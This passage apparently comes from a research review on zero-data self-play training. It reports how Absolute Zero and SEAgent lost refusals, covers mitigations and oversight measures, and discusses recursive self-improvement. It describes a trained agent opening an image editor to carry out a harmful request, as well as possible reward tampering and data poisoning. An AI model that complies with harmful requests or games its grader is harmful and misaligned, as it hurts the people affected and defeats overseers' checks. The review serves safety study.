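All 14 scores fell. The 7B base model's drop on HEx-PHI was only eight requests and could be chance, but SALAD-Bench is large enough to rule out chance as the cause of its drops of 6 to 9 points. The biggest change was on RedCode-Gen, where the 7B coder model refused 50 requests before training and one afterwards.

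A rambling or useless response can count as safe, which may explain why the base models' starting scores seem high despite their having little safety training. Some of the decline may therefore reflect greater competence, because a model that has learned to answer fully will also answer harmful requests more fully, even if it is no more willing to help.

That explanation does not work for RedCode-Gen, which counts only clear refusals. The coder models refused almost a third of its requests before training, perhaps because their pretraining text included examples of assistants declining. During self-play, a refusal would have broken the format rules or counted as a wrong answer, so it is not surprising that the models came to refuse less often.

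Shao and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero themselves for 200 steps on the two 7B models and repeated HarmBench every 10 steps. The share of safe responses declined gradually.

Self-training can weaken refusals in models that have already learned to refuse harmful requests. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with Absolute Zero and with EVOL-RL, another self-training method. Before this training, the models refused 96% to 99% of 520 harmful requests. Their refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 steps, and reached about 70% to 75% after 500 steps.

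The pattern held for three model families and two training methods, so it is probably not specific to Qwen. However, all three models are small, and the results can't be compared directly with the base models' smaller losses because the tests were different.

### Losing refusals without gaining harmful aims

Both studies mostly measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. A model could comply with every such request and still do nothing harmful unprompted. Neither study tests whether a self-trained model has acquired harmful aims of its own, for example by checking whether it hides mistakes from an evaluator or sabotages work without being asked.

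There is some reason to look for such aims. Shao and colleagues cite a study by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on insecure code led it to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. But Betley's group chose the insecure examples deliberately. When Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions from Absolute Zero's self-play, they found ordinary programming tasks and nothing explicitly harmful.

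Self-play on harmless tasks lowered the 7B coder model's safe rate from 70.5% to 63.5%. To find out why, Shao and colleagues took the original model and used supervised fine-tuning to train it on the correctly solved problems from self-play. This lowered its safe rate to 52.25%. They suggest that the pressure to improve at the task may be the main cause.

Intensive training on a narrow set of tasks may weaken refusals whether or not it uses a reward, as earlier research on harmless fine-tuning found. This broader explanation fits the result at least as well. Self-play did less damage here than training the model to imitate its own solutions, which counts against the idea that self-play is especially harmful.

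A more useful comparison would be with the same model trained by ordinary RLVR on human-written programming questions for the same number of steps. If refusals fell by the same amount, the lack of a human task-setter would not be the cause. Neither study reports this comparison.

The loss matters more when a model can act. Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising tasks. A separate generator sets the tasks and makes them harder as the agent improves. On 140 risky tasks, the rate of unsafe completion rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after training. In one example, a user wanted to insert a horrific picture into a normal video to startle viewers. The original agent refused this kind of request, while the trained agent opened an image editor and started work.

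SEAgent had also become much better at using software, so some of the increase may come from tasks it had previously tried but failed to finish. Unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on tasks with phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks with CAPTCHAs.

### Attempts to preserve refusals

The simplest remedy is more safety training after self-play. Shao and colleagues trained the 7B base model on 1,000 pairs of responses, teaching it to prefer the safer one in each pair. Its HarmBench score, which had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5% after self-play, rose to 62.75%, recovering 13 of the 18 safe responses it had lost. This training used an outside dataset and human supervision, so a developer who adopts it gives up some of the independence that zero-data training offers.

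Liu, Fu and Ho try to prevent the loss during training. They use a transcoder, a separate network that describes the activity inside a model as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then look for the features that make a refusal more likely across three collections of harmful prompts, 1,429 in all. Fewer than 2% of features qualify. During self-play, a penalty discourages changes in how those features respond:

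training objective = self-play objective − λ × change in the refusal features

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the other features can change freely. Liu, Fu and Ho report that this preserves refusals better than an added safety reward, with little loss of ability. They also prove that if the measured change stays below ε, the average probability of refusal changes by at most C√ε. This guarantee holds only if training keeps the change small, and C may be large enough to make the limit uninformative. The method also needs a model that already refuses reliably, so it suits instruction-tuned models better than the base models in the original Absolute Zero experiments.

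Self-play can also be used for safety training. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) does this with three roles and cites DuoGuard, an earlier system that trains an attacker against a defender. But responses to safety requests can't be checked the way a program's output can, so someone still has to decide which refusals are right. A model that refused everything would pass every test of harmful requests but be useless. *TriPlay-RL* describes balancing safety and usefulness as an unsolved difficulty for self-improving systems.

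Yu, Mou and colleagues propose a wider set of safeguards but report no safety scores before and after self-play, so their study cannot show whether the safeguards work. One safeguard would check individual reasoning steps and penalise only the unsafe ones. Another would flag answers that change when the question is slightly reworded. They also discuss outsiders who might plant harmful material in the training data or tamper with the scoring. These attacks are a greater threat to systems that read documents or search the web than to Absolute Zero, which takes in no outside text during training.

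### What overseers lose and what they keep

A developer using a fixed dataset can read a sample of the questions before training, remove whole subjects and add examples of refusals. When a model sets its own tasks, most of them do not exist until training is under way, and later tasks depend on what the model has already learned. Shao and colleagues list this limited control over data as one of the main differences between self-improving systems and ordinary fine-tuning.

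Inspecting the tasks in advance would probably not have prevented the losses they measured, though. A reviewer would have found little to object to in Absolute Zero's programming tasks, and the refusals would still have disappeared. Testing the model itself is a more direct way to catch this kind of damage.

Overseers of a zero-data system still have several means of control:

- **Logs.** The system can record every task, answer and reward. At Absolute Zero's published settings, a full run produces about 96,000 proposals, too many to read but easy to sample. If 1% of them were of some worrying kind, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one about 95% of the time. For a kind that made up 0.1%, the sample would need to be about 3,000.
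- **The filter.** People write the rules that admit tasks to training. They can add a rule against certain subjects or hold back a suspicious batch for review.
- **The checker.** The interpreter stays the same throughout the run, so a change in the model cannot change what counts as a correct output.
- **Held-out tests.** Developers can test each saved version for both ability and safety on questions that never enter training.

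Shao and colleagues recommend testing every change before it takes effect, keeping a permanent record, and being able to return to an earlier safe version. They ran HarmBench every 10 steps, which suggests that such testing is practical for small models, although the tests can detect only the kinds of harm that someone thought to include. Returning to an earlier version would discard whatever the model had learned since, so a developer would have to decide how much loss of safety justifies doing so.

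People have less of this control over systems without an outside checker. In *G-Zero*, the reward comes from how a hint changes the probability the model assigns to its own response. Huang, Liu and colleagues present this as a step toward "self-aligning systems completely independent of human ground truth". People could still read such a system's logs and test its behaviour, but the logs would contain no independent judgment of which responses were good.

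### Running programs that nobody has read

Absolute Zero has to run each proposed program to find its output, and it does so before anyone has seen the code. Even a program that isn't malicious might fill the computer's memory, overwrite a file or never finish. The forbidden-package check cannot rule out all of these problems.

The usual precaution is a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own temporary files and strict limits on time, memory and processing power. It should have no network connection and no access to passwords or private data. The system can delete the environment after each run, along with any damage. Shao and colleagues put this kind of isolation first on their checklist for deploying self-improving agents.

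Isolation also protects the reward. If a program could reach the stored answers or the grading code, it could earn a high score without solving the task, and training would reinforce the behavior that produced it. The grading code therefore belongs outside the sandbox. Isolation doesn't affect what the model learns from legitimate tasks, so even a perfectly isolated run could make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

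### The place of self-set tasks in recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could improve itself, and each improvement could make the next one easier. In their survey, Chen and colleagues classify zero-data self-play as "training-time self-iteration", in which a model produces data or rewards that change its own parameters. They separate this from systems that do AI research, for example by proposing hypotheses and running experiments.

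Their most important distinction concerns the evaluator, meaning whatever decides that a change is an improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, outside evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the evaluator or the method of improvement, with no fixed outside check. Absolute Zero is bounded by this definition, because the model changes its tasks but not the Python interpreter or the reward formula. R-Zero is harder to classify because people fixed its voting rule, but the votes come from a Solver that changes during training.

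Chen and colleagues also ask who checks the improvements. In most of the work they survey, an automatic signal guides the system while people examine the results and decide whether to use them. The published zero-data experiments fit this description, since researchers still set up each run and judge its results. However, the survey's categories cover only who checks progress toward a goal, not whether it is still the right goal. Absolute Zero's models improved at code and mathematics, as intended, but they also refused less often, which the reward did not measure.

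The concern is that letting a model write its own tasks removes a human check on training. More computing power can then allow more training without more human work, and nobody has to approve the next batch of tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest extending the method to the web, scientific experiments and the physical world, where a badly chosen task could do harm before anyone reviewed it. The measured loss of refusals shows that a model can become more capable and less safe even when every task looks harmless.

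The results so far are evidence against a runaway process. Gains usually shrink after a few rounds, whereas recursive improvement would require each round to make the next one easier. The published experiments mostly use small models, and the most reliable experiments depend on a checker that people built. Even a good checker does not guarantee steady progress. Chen and colleagues cite work by Lin in which a model was trained with a reward based on verified answers, and its coding accuracy rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero.

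Zero-data training also automates only one part of AI development. A proposer can choose the next programming exercise, but it does not decide that programming is worth learning, design a better training algorithm or build a checker for a new subject. Chen and colleagues identify the choice of research direction as a remaining bottleneck, and that choice includes deciding what is worth evaluating.

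On present evidence, the loss of refusals is a more immediate problem in published systems than a self-accelerating loop. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders see only the work that leading AI companies choose to publish, so plateaus in small open models are weak evidence about larger private ones.
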